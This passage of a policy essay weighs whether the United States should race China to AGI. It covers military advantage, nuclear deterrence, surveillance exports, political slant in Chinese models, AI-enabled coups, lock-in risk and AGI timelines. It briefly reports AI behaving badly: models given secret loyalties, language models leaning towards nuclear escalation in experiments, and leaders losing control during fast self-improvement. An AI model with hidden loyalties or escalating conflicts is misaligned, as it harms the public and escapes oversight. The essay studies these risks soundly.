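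Physical production is another obstacle. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe consider it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Progress in robotics has also been comparatively slow, and AGI would speed up a weapon's design more easily than its testing. Steckler describes THAAD, an American missile-defence system that took 16 years to go from its first contract in 1992 to its first deployment, partly because of years of failed tests. A leader would have to cut that time by 96 per cent to get such a system into service within seven months.

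Rivals would also try to prevent the leader from getting far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, but stopping a determined, well-resourced state takes level five. A state that feared subjugation could steal the leading model, sabotage its developer or bomb its data centres.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might put the leader out of reach before any of this could happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, and then no state would have the advantage. They say none of their reasons is conclusive. In a table of illustrative payoffs, they use these reasons to lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. That is the same value as when neither side races, so a country whose rival holds back no longer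 gains by racing. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and a reader who still expects a decisive advantage could change the 3 back to a 4.

### Why controllable AGI raises the stake

If AGI is easy to control, the leader's own AI no longer stands in its way. A state can dominate others with AGI only if the AGI obeys it:

*chance of a usable decisive advantage = chance of keeping control × chance that controlled AGI is decisive*

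Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that controlled AGI would be decisive. If the leader has a 60 per cent chance of keeping control, its chance of a usable advantage is 18 per cent. If it has a 98 per cent chance of keeping control, its chance of a usable advantage rises to about 29 per cent. A low extinction risk therefore does not make second place safer, and it can make domination by a rival more likely.

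The military value of a lead depends largely on why the risk is low. If developers have learned to control very powerful systems, the leading country could use them against other countries, and what it did with them would depend on its political values. An AGI that is safe only because it is too weak to overpower anyone would also be too weak to let one state dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race would then be much less frightening, because the loser might still catch up.

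### What a follower can do

A follower with nuclear weapons can deter the leader without matching its forces, as long as it can retaliate. If it had 300 warheads, and an AI-guided first strike and missile defences stopped 99 per cent of them, three would still get through. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could weaken this kind of deterrence by locating missiles and submarines or by disabling the systems that command them. Even a mistaken belief that a rival could do this might lead a country to keep its weapons ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive power.

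AI can also help a country hide its weapons. ScienceBlog describes RAND's idea for software that would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move forces while no satellite is overhead. The searching side has to combine data from many sensors. This problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Approximate answers are often good enough, but a country with an AI lead could not rely on them if it had to find nearly all of 300 warheads at once.

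Rivals could also threaten the leader's AI projects directly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states expect rivals to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow the leader only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. It could also become dangerous. If the leader's defences could stop sabotage and hacking, rivals would have only missiles left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a false report.

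Deterrence also gives the follower time to catch up. The follower can copy or steal the leader's model, but that helps only if it has the skill and computing power to run and improve it. It can also put its own, slightly weaker models to better military use, as the American and Japanese navies did with the aircraft carrier. A country that had closed its laboratories would have to rely on deterrence for years while it rebuilt them.

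## Which political values the leader could protect or spread

How a country would use an AGI that obeyed it depends on who governs the country. Many people who want the United States to stay ahead argue that the first state with very powerful AI should be a democracy, because an authoritarian state could make its rule permanent and weaken freedom elsewhere.

Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it improves the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats depend on. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply of chips and building quickly. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported its efforts to promote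 democracy.

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all, and said that Beijing wants to use the technology to control its population and to spread that system around the world. In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner gives a reason such a system might never end. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who could turn against them, but a dictator with superintelligence could have robot forces that always obey and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes a similar warning from Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir: "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Karp and Andreessen both have money in American AI, so the claim should be checked, though that isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

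China could reduce freedom abroad by force, by selling surveillance and censorship tools, or through the influence of widely used models and technical standards. CNAS (2026) similarly distinguishes the Communist Party's direct use of AI from the spread of Chinese systems through open weights and low prices. Of these three routes, only force clearly requires China to be ahead in AI.

### Domination by force

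China would need a decisive strategic advantage to impose its political system on a distant great power, and even a long lead in AI might not provide one. It would also have to want to impose that system. China suppressed the protest movement in Hong Kong, and it claims Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people. These cases show that it will restrict freedom in places it regards as its own, but they are weak evidence that it would want to govern Americans or Europeans.

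Coercing Taiwan could take a much smaller advantage than coercing the United States, which has nuclear weapons. People in Taiwan therefore have more reason than Americans to fear a Chinese lead. But for them too, a lead in AI models matters only if China's armed forces can turn it into better weapons before the other side does.

### Surveillance in China and abroad

The best evidence on AI and authoritarian rule comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. They tested whether the technology worked by looking at weather that usually brings more people out to protest, which had less effect in places that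 had already bought a lot of the technology. The companies that sold it also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract.

The weather test is indirect, and places that buy many cameras may also police protests more heavily in other ways. Still, the results suggest that AI can protect an authoritarian government from its own citizens. China's government got this protection by adopting facial recognition, and American companies' lead in most other kinds of AI did not prevent it.

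Language models could extend surveillance from faces to private messages, which no police force has enough staff to read. Models a few months behind the frontier would probably be good enough for much of this work, and American models can do it too. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, mentions an Anthropic report that lists surveillance among the misuses of Claude. If Chinese companies gain as much from copying as IFP estimates, faster American progress could give Chinese police better tools sooner.

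In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists counted 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 201 deals for facial recognition and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American AI exports or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. They also found that the purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

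That last finding doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A government that is becoming more repressive might buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time, even if the cameras made little difference. The pattern of buyers is more informative, because it suggests that autocrats find something in Chinese surveillance AI that American surveillance AI lacks. But China became the largest exporter of facial recognition without having the best AI overall. Its companies had a large customer in their own government.

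Changing the pace of frontier development in the United States would therefore have little effect on these sales. Amodei's coalition might help if it could offer wavering governments something much better on condition that they respected their citizens' rights. This would require a lead large enough for buyers to notice and a leader willing to lose customers who refused the conditions.

### Political influence through models

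Chinese rules introduced in 2023 require public-facing models to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review. Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected about 85 per cent of prompts on politically sensitive topics in China. Models built under these rules have spread abroad. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen more than three billion times, and that Airbnb and Uber use it. Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the Hong Kong protests in 2019.

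The US government tests foreign models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This ratio doesn't show how common such answers were, because 8 per cent against 2 per cent would give the same ratio as 80 against 20.

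When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that Moonshot released in November 2025, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points on average. The rate was 7 per cent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. People who write to the model in Chinese, including many outside China, therefore get much more slanted answers than an American company that uses it in English.

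More recent official evaluations have focused on other subjects. In May 2026 CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered capability and cost but not politics, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dealt with hacking. Officials have also privately tested some models for political bias. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes a memo in which they scored Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 on whether the models answered and how closely their answers followed Beijing's line. A user can see that a model has refused to answer, but may not notice that an answer is slanted.

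The newest independent test, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), found more variety. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations and others who have documented the violations. Beijing influences American models too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media get into developers' training data. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An American lead would not remove this influence, because American companies train on much of the same text.

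Companies that adopt a Chinese model can also change it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which the company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When researchers asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, but the new model answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This is one company's experiment. Running a Chinese model on one's own computers doesn't by itself remove the censorship.

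The influence of Chinese models depends mostly on who uses them and for what. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that these models can reshape the global order without beating OpenAI or Anthropic if they are useful, available and widely adopted. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes this as a different theory of leadership, in which a country wins by getting its AI used everywhere rather than by building one breakthrough model.

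An investigation published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) supports this. The committee reports that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It warns that a company that adopts a model also imports the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. That is a reasonable worry about a chatbot that answers schoolchildren's history questions. It is harder to see how those priorities would affect a model that routes support tickets, though such a model could still have security flaws.

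The committee's remedies include an American alternative at a price companies will pay. A longer American lead would not provide that alternative if the best models stayed closed and expensive. Some users also seem to be losing interest in Chinese AI without Washington's intervention. Free Press Journal reports that downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. Even after doubling the half-year figure, that is a drop of nearly 60 per cent. The launch of R1 made 2025 an unusual year, but Australia, Taiwan and Italy have also barred DeepSeek from government systems. Censorship may make Chinese models less popular in the countries where Beijing would most like to influence opinion.

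Technical standards and international rules work in a similar way. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) explains that China promotes global AI rules that emphasise sovereignty and state control. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were helping to write facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A country gains this kind of influence by sending experts to meetings, winning other governments' votes and selling a lot of equipment. It can do all of this without the best model, although it would probably find it harder to persuade anyone if it stopped developing AI altogether.

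### How the argument looks from China

Chinese commentators reject the idea that the United States is defending freedom. In *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, Chen quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, says the same about AI development in general. Both objected after Amodei proposed that democracies slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

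A party newspaper has obvious reasons to print this criticism, but American policy partly supports it. Common Dreams quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The democratic coalition Amodei proposes would also seek military superiority over its opponents. Chinese officials who read these plans could fear an American lead for the same reason that Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese one, and the more they fear it, the harder it is for them to accept second place.

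This doesn't rebut Aschenbrenner's worry about what China would do with superintelligence, since a country can be defending its own dominance and still be right that its rival's would be worse. But it does mean that moral claims about democracy will not persuade Beijing to slow down, so an agreement would have to protect China's interests as well.

### Concentration of power at home

The argument for a democratic lead assumes that the leading country will stay democratic. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Someone who tries to seize power today needs help from soldiers, officials and police, and can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company could seize power without their help.

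Davidson and colleagues identify several ways AI could help a few people seize power. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader rather than the law. Developers could build secret loyalties into a model that an army or government later adopts. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons that nobody else has.

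A single project far ahead of all others would make each of these easier. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to run such a project, which might well strengthen the country against China while giving very few people enormous power. Several American laboratories of similar ability could instead keep the country ahead of China and still limit one another's power. Slowing down could also concentrate power if the government stopped everyone except one approved developer.

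Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, making rules against using them in a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. These safeguards take time to set up, and a government rushing to beat China may not wait for them. Amodei accepts part of the concern about coups. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he listed democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to seize control, although he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first.

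Common Dreams goes further and calls surveillance at home a greater threat to American democracy than Chinese influence. The article doesn't provide evidence for that ranking, and Americans can resist surveillance through courts, elections and a free press in ways that Chinese citizens can't. But AI might weaken those protections, so someone who wants an American lead to protect freedom should also care about who controls the leading systems.

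### When a dictatorship counts almost as much as extinction

Grace, who doubts that a rival's values would lead to a much worse future, points out that countries with quite different cultures have shown similar caution about technologies such as human cloning. This is some evidence that they share moral concerns, but little evidence that they agree about free speech or elections. Her imagined opponent replies that even if all humans would eventually reach similar values, a foolish government might lock in a badly considered version of what it wanted at the time.

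Lock-in makes a dictatorship comparable to extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that causes extinction or permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. If humanity could survive for millions of years, most of the people who could ever live have not been born yet. Extinction would prevent them from being born, while a permanent world dictatorship might allow them to live but deprive them of most of what makes life good.

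This comparison works only if the dictatorship lasts. The Soviet Union existed for 69 years, about 0.007 per cent of a million years. Dictatorships usually end because a leader dies and the successors change course, soldiers and officials switch sides, or people see that life is better abroad. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Citizens of a world government would also have no freer countries to compare it with. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more, though nobody can test this.

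To compare the two dangers, let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *v* be the value of a future under lasting dictatorship. Then

*equivalent extinction risk = increase in the chance of lasting dictatorship × (1 − v)*

Suppose that slowing down would make China 50 percentage points more likely to get AGI first, and that controlled AGI has a 30 per cent chance of being decisive. Suppose also that a victorious China would have a 30 per cent chance of imposing a lasting dictatorship, and a victorious United States a 10 per cent chance. Slowing down would then increase the chance of lasting dictatorship by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how much the result depends on *v*.

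| Value of a future under lasting dictatorship | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|
| −5% of a free future | 3.15 percentage points |
| 5% | 2.85 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 0.3 points |

The top two rows use values from Grace's spreadsheet, in which a mediocre lock-in is worth either plus or minus 5 per cent of utopia. If extinction is worth zero, a 5 per cent chance that the rival would spoil even a well-built AI makes its victory about as bad as a 5 per cent risk of extinction. So even the fairly small difference Grace assumes between the two sides matters a great deal when AI is otherwise safe. In her example, safety work is still the better choice because it prevents a larger danger.

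People who care mostly about those alive today will tend to choose a row near the bottom. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas about 1.4 billion people already live under China's government, and few of them would say their lives are almost worthless. But a future dictatorship with perfect surveillance could be much harsher than China is now, and someone who expected widespread torture might think it worse than extinction.

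If the total extinction risk from AI is 1 per cent, slowing down can reduce it by at most one percentage point. With the invented numbers above and a *v* of 5 per cent, the added risk of dictatorship from slowing down is as bad as 2.85 points of extinction risk, so racing looks better. If the total risk were higher and slowing down reduced it by 5 points, slowing down would be the better choice. Racing also looks worse if the American winner is more likely to abuse its power. If the chance that a victorious United States would impose a lasting dictatorship were 25 per cent instead of 10, the 2.85 points would fall to about 0.7, and a slowdown that removed most of a 1 per cent extinction risk would be worth it.

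## The case in which no path to AGI exists

If nobody can build AGI, nobody can use it to make a dictatorship permanent. AI is also much less likely to provide a decisive military advantage or cause extinction. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) said that the United States is in two races with China: a familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage, and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. If there is no path to AGI, only the familiar race is real, although governments may still believe in the other.

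### Impossible, unreachable by present methods, or far off

People who doubt that AGI is coming may mean that nobody can ever build it, that today's methods won't lead to it, or that it is decades away.

Hardly anyone prominent argues that AGI is impossible. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng as someone who has questioned whether AGI will ever exist, which is a weaker claim than saying it can't exist. It is also hard to see how anyone could prove that AGI is impossible, since if one method failed, there would be others to try.

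Better-known scientists share the doubt about methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued for a different route to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that he has always thought projections of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark".

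Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, don't fit any of the three positions. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they think AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years. AGI is indeed vaguely defined. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) finds definitions that range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life.

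The best evidence for the view that AGI is decades away is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the experts' chance of AGI by then is only about 40 per cent (half of 80). Multiplying medians is rough, but it shows that the panel takes seriously both AGI within 25 years and no AGI this century.

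Other forecasters expect AGI sooner. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* lists an estimate of about a decade from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and a 50 per cent chance by 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus. An article in Lawfare cites a much later estimate, from a survey in which AI researchers did not put the chance of fully automating labour at 50 per cent until the 2100s. Full automation is a harder goal than AGI if it includes manual work.

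### What the results of 2026 change

Critics have often said that language models cope badly with unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test around such problems, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This weakens one of the main arguments for doubting present methods, but it doesn't refute LeCun, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI, so part of that result comes from the software. Whether the model and software together still count as "present methods" is partly a matter of definition.

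Results on longer tasks are more relevant to timing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from roughly three hours for a leading model of August 2025 to at least 16 hours for one that METR tested in March 2026. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AI agents still do less well on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

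Forecasters have responded to the year's progress by moving their AGI dates earlier. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, only one of the people it follows did so during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did. They read the same news and each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly all of them had moved their dates later or left them unchanged the year before, so they may do so again.

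None of this is much evidence about whether AGI is possible in principle, because a system can improve for years and still fall short of it. It also leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's view largely unaffected, because they would look for evidence in how firms and hospitals use AI. So far, AI has had little measurable effect on American productivity.

### A race with no finish line

Each doubt about AGI weakens the case for protecting today's lead in a different way. If AGI is impossible, no country can reach it first. If language models are the wrong method, the United States is ahead in a technology that won't lead to AGI, although its chips and researchers would still be useful for whatever replaced it. If AGI is 25 years away, a seven-month lead now is almost no help in predicting who will build it. The Lawfare article argues that even a decade's delay changes what governments should do. Unlike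 the other two possibilities, a delay only postpones the dangers of AGI, so a country would have to reconsider as the date approached.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined end, and that without one, countries are simply competing. They write that "there is no GDP race". They say this about AI that gives nobody a decisive advantage, the outcome one would expect if AGI is out of reach.

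In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) extend this to weapons. They describe military AI as an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They think anyone who means this by "winning" should say so openly.

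They also think moving faster can help the other side. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that letting a model reason at length before answering works on a large scale. Other companies then knew what to aim for, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Leads in some technologies do last. Besides stealth aircraft, Arbel and Tokson cite the machines that print the most advanced chips, a field in which a few producers have stayed ahead for decades. So a country might keep a long lead in chips while repeatedly gaining and losing the lead in models. Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead in AI worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry.

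AI could help improve AI without becoming AGI, and this might let a leader pull further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because computing power has diminishing returns. Going from 10 units to 100 improves AI about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Unless self-improvement escaped this pattern, rivals would start to catch up once their own systems could also improve themselves.

### How a technology shifts power by spreading

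Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the most developed theory of what decides a competition of this kind. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. Ding believes that a country rises by putting such a technology to use across its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whereas many scholars believe that it rises by dominating the newest industries early and keeping the profits.

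In his account, this takes decades. An invention does little for productivity until firms in many industries have adapted it to their own work, and for that they need many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. Mechanics' institutes trained such engineers through night lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities created computer science degrees to train them in the computer age. The country that trains the most people to apply the technology gets the largest rise in productivity, which leads to economic power.

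Ding's most relevant example for AI is from the late 19th century, when the United States overtook Britain as the world's leading economy. On the conventional view, Germany should have taken the lead, because it had outstanding scientists and dominated the new chemical industry. But American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and applied basic chemical processes far more widely than the Germans did.

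Five scholars debate the theory in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. Daniel Drezner finds the theory persuasive about the past but of little use to governments, which can't tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose and rarely plan decades ahead. He also says it leaves out politics, since the spread of a technology creates losers who may resist it. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication of which technologies will be general-purpose by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding infers which institutions worked from the fact that the technology spread. Ding accepts that he has not specified what makes training effective.

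David Kang questions Ding's account of Japan, which dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. Ding attributes this to the slow spread of computers through the rest of Japan's economy. Kang thinks Japan was always unlikely to catch up because its population was so much smaller, and that its failure to reform its economy explains more than its use of computers does. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's, compared with about 65 per cent for China's now. Japan's GDP share answers the claim that it never came close, but the failure to reform could still explain much of what happened next.

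Ding claims less for the theory than some of his readers do. In an interview with the European think tank ECIPE (2025), he said he had not tried to explain everything behind Britain's rise, only how technology could have produced it if technology was the driving force. So his evidence can't show that whoever adopts AI fastest will become the leading power, because something other than technology may matter more.

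Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. If AI could do the work of fitting itself into each firm, a country would not need to train so many engineers. This is a serious problem for Ding's theory if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, firms will still need people to do that work, and the history of electricity and machine tools is a better guide.

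If Ding is right, a short lead matters little. Suppose, for example, that AI takes 30 years to spread through one economy, and that a rival starts seven months later but needs only 25 years. The rival finishes almost four and a half years earlier. An extra seven months' lead at the frontier would close only a small part of that gap.

It is less clear which country is adopting AI faster. Ding thinks the United States is better placed because it has more of the necessary software skills and its businesses have adopted more of the technology. Horowitz and Kahn think China may already be ahead in using robots, and they point to its AI Plus plan, which aims for widespread use in particular industries by 2027. The plan is weak evidence of what firms do, and Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. But if Horowitz and Kahn are right, keeping the best models would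 not stop the United States from falling behind.

### Giving up AI or giving up the frontier

AGI being out of reach would be a strange reason for a country to stop using AI. The country would lose earlier cancer diagnoses and whatever AI adds to productivity. It would gain little safety, because hostile governments and criminals would still have AI, and the country would face them without AI tools to find and repair its own weaknesses.

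Horowitz and Kahn want far more adoption of AI. They propose AI training for public employees of all kinds, and better data systems and computing infrastructure for government. They cite estimates that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 per cent of trials never reach everyday use. These figures come from industry surveys, date from 2025 at the latest, and depend heavily on what counts as failure. If they are even roughly right, many organisations have more to gain from making existing models work than from waiting for better ones.

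Horowitz and Kahn support this with the history of the car. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built his combustion engine in 1876, but cars became common only after decades of improvements. Ford, an American company, then dominated the early market because it was better at production, not because it had a better engine. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AGI is not close, partly because the models of 2025 reasoned shallowly and generalised badly. The results of 2026 weaken that argument, but the history of the car would be just as relevant if AI kept improving quickly.

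Giving up the race for the frontier is much more reasonable, because the race is so expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* compares an earlier level of spending to a dozen Manhattan Projects every year. By contrast, Acemoglu's higher estimate of AI's benefit is 1.5 per cent of GDP after ten years, or about $465 billion a year in an American economy of roughly $31 trillion.

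That comparison exaggerates the waste. Data centres last for years and earn money abroad, and much of their work has nothing to do with a race. Companies use the same computing power to train models and to answer customers' requests, as an article in Foreign Affairs points out. Qian cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together would use about 62 per cent of their computing power for training. If the same share applied to all $725 billion, training would account for about $450 billion. The true amount must be lower, because the four companies also run search engines, shops and ordinary cloud services.

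Some of the money spent on training would still be useful if AGI proved unreachable. Work at the frontier also produces better versions of ordinary systems, such as coding assistants and translation tools, and companies can distil large models into small, cheap ones. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that some of the best policies for leading in AI today, including support for research and for electricity supply, will also bring more advanced systems closer. This makes it hard for a government to fund today's AI and the pursuit of more advanced systems separately.

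Because work towards AGI also produces commercial models, abandoning the pursuit of AGI saves less than the full amount spent on it, but it still saves something. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a model that will bring in $80 million from ordinary customers, and goes ahead because it values a small chance of reaching AGI first at another $30 million. If AGI is unreachable, the company loses only $20 million of the $100 million. Without the hope of AGI, it would cancel that model but still build any model that paid for itself. Customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it, so even the cancelled model might have been worth building for the country as a whole.

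Most of this money also belongs to private investors, who can stop when they lose faith in AGI. A government that doubts that AGI is achievable can decline to subsidise the attempt without forbidding it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention one proposal such a government could reject, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 advice that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

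One country can save money by leaving expensive research to others and copying much of what they discover, as OpenAI did when it built its early models on the transformer, which Google had published in 2017. If every country waited, ordinary AI would improve more slowly for all of them. A country that gave up the frontier would also be betting that the sceptics of AGI are right. Keeping some capable laboratories is insurance against their being wrong, and it costs far less than trying to stay ahead.

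### Racing towards something that doesn't exist

Two governments can race for AGI even if no one can build it, because they act on what they believe. Marcus thinks that people who warned of imminent AGI, hoping to slow the field down, sped it up. Belief in AGI also suits companies that want looser regulation or government contracts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on how easily invoking China gets results in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

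Arbel and Tokson describe how such a race could sustain itself. Each country invests because it fears the other, and each new investment looks to the other like proof of hostile intent. Besides wasting money, the race might lead a frightened government to attack its rival's project, even if that project was never going to work. So even a country convinced that AGI is unreachable has a reason to reassure its rival, and one way is to stop announcing that it intends to dominate the world through AI.

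### Grave harm from ordinary AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI distorts debates about how AI affects society now. People who worry about extinction can make a similar mistake if they conclude that AI short of AGI would be harmless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people, and some of the routes they describe to such a catastrophe don't need AGI. The clearest is nuclear war. They cite 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. An enemy might also manipulate the AI that advises a country's commanders. Even reliable systems could be dangerous if they sped up a crisis so much that leaders had no time to check a warning or telephone the other side. But Dung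 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that a well-trained system might make calmer decisions than frightened people do.

A race makes these dangers worse even when the goal is an ordinary military advantage. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson expect commanders under such pressure to hand too many decisions to machines because machines are faster. They also expect AI weapons to spread to rogue states and armed groups, as nuclear technology spread to Pakistan and North Korea.

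Slowing frontier development would reduce some of these harms, especially those that grow as models get better at hacking. It would do little to stop a general from trusting an existing model too much. A government can address that problem with less sacrifice by keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, since it could still use AI in its hospitals and laboratories.

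## What restraint gains when extinction is unlikely

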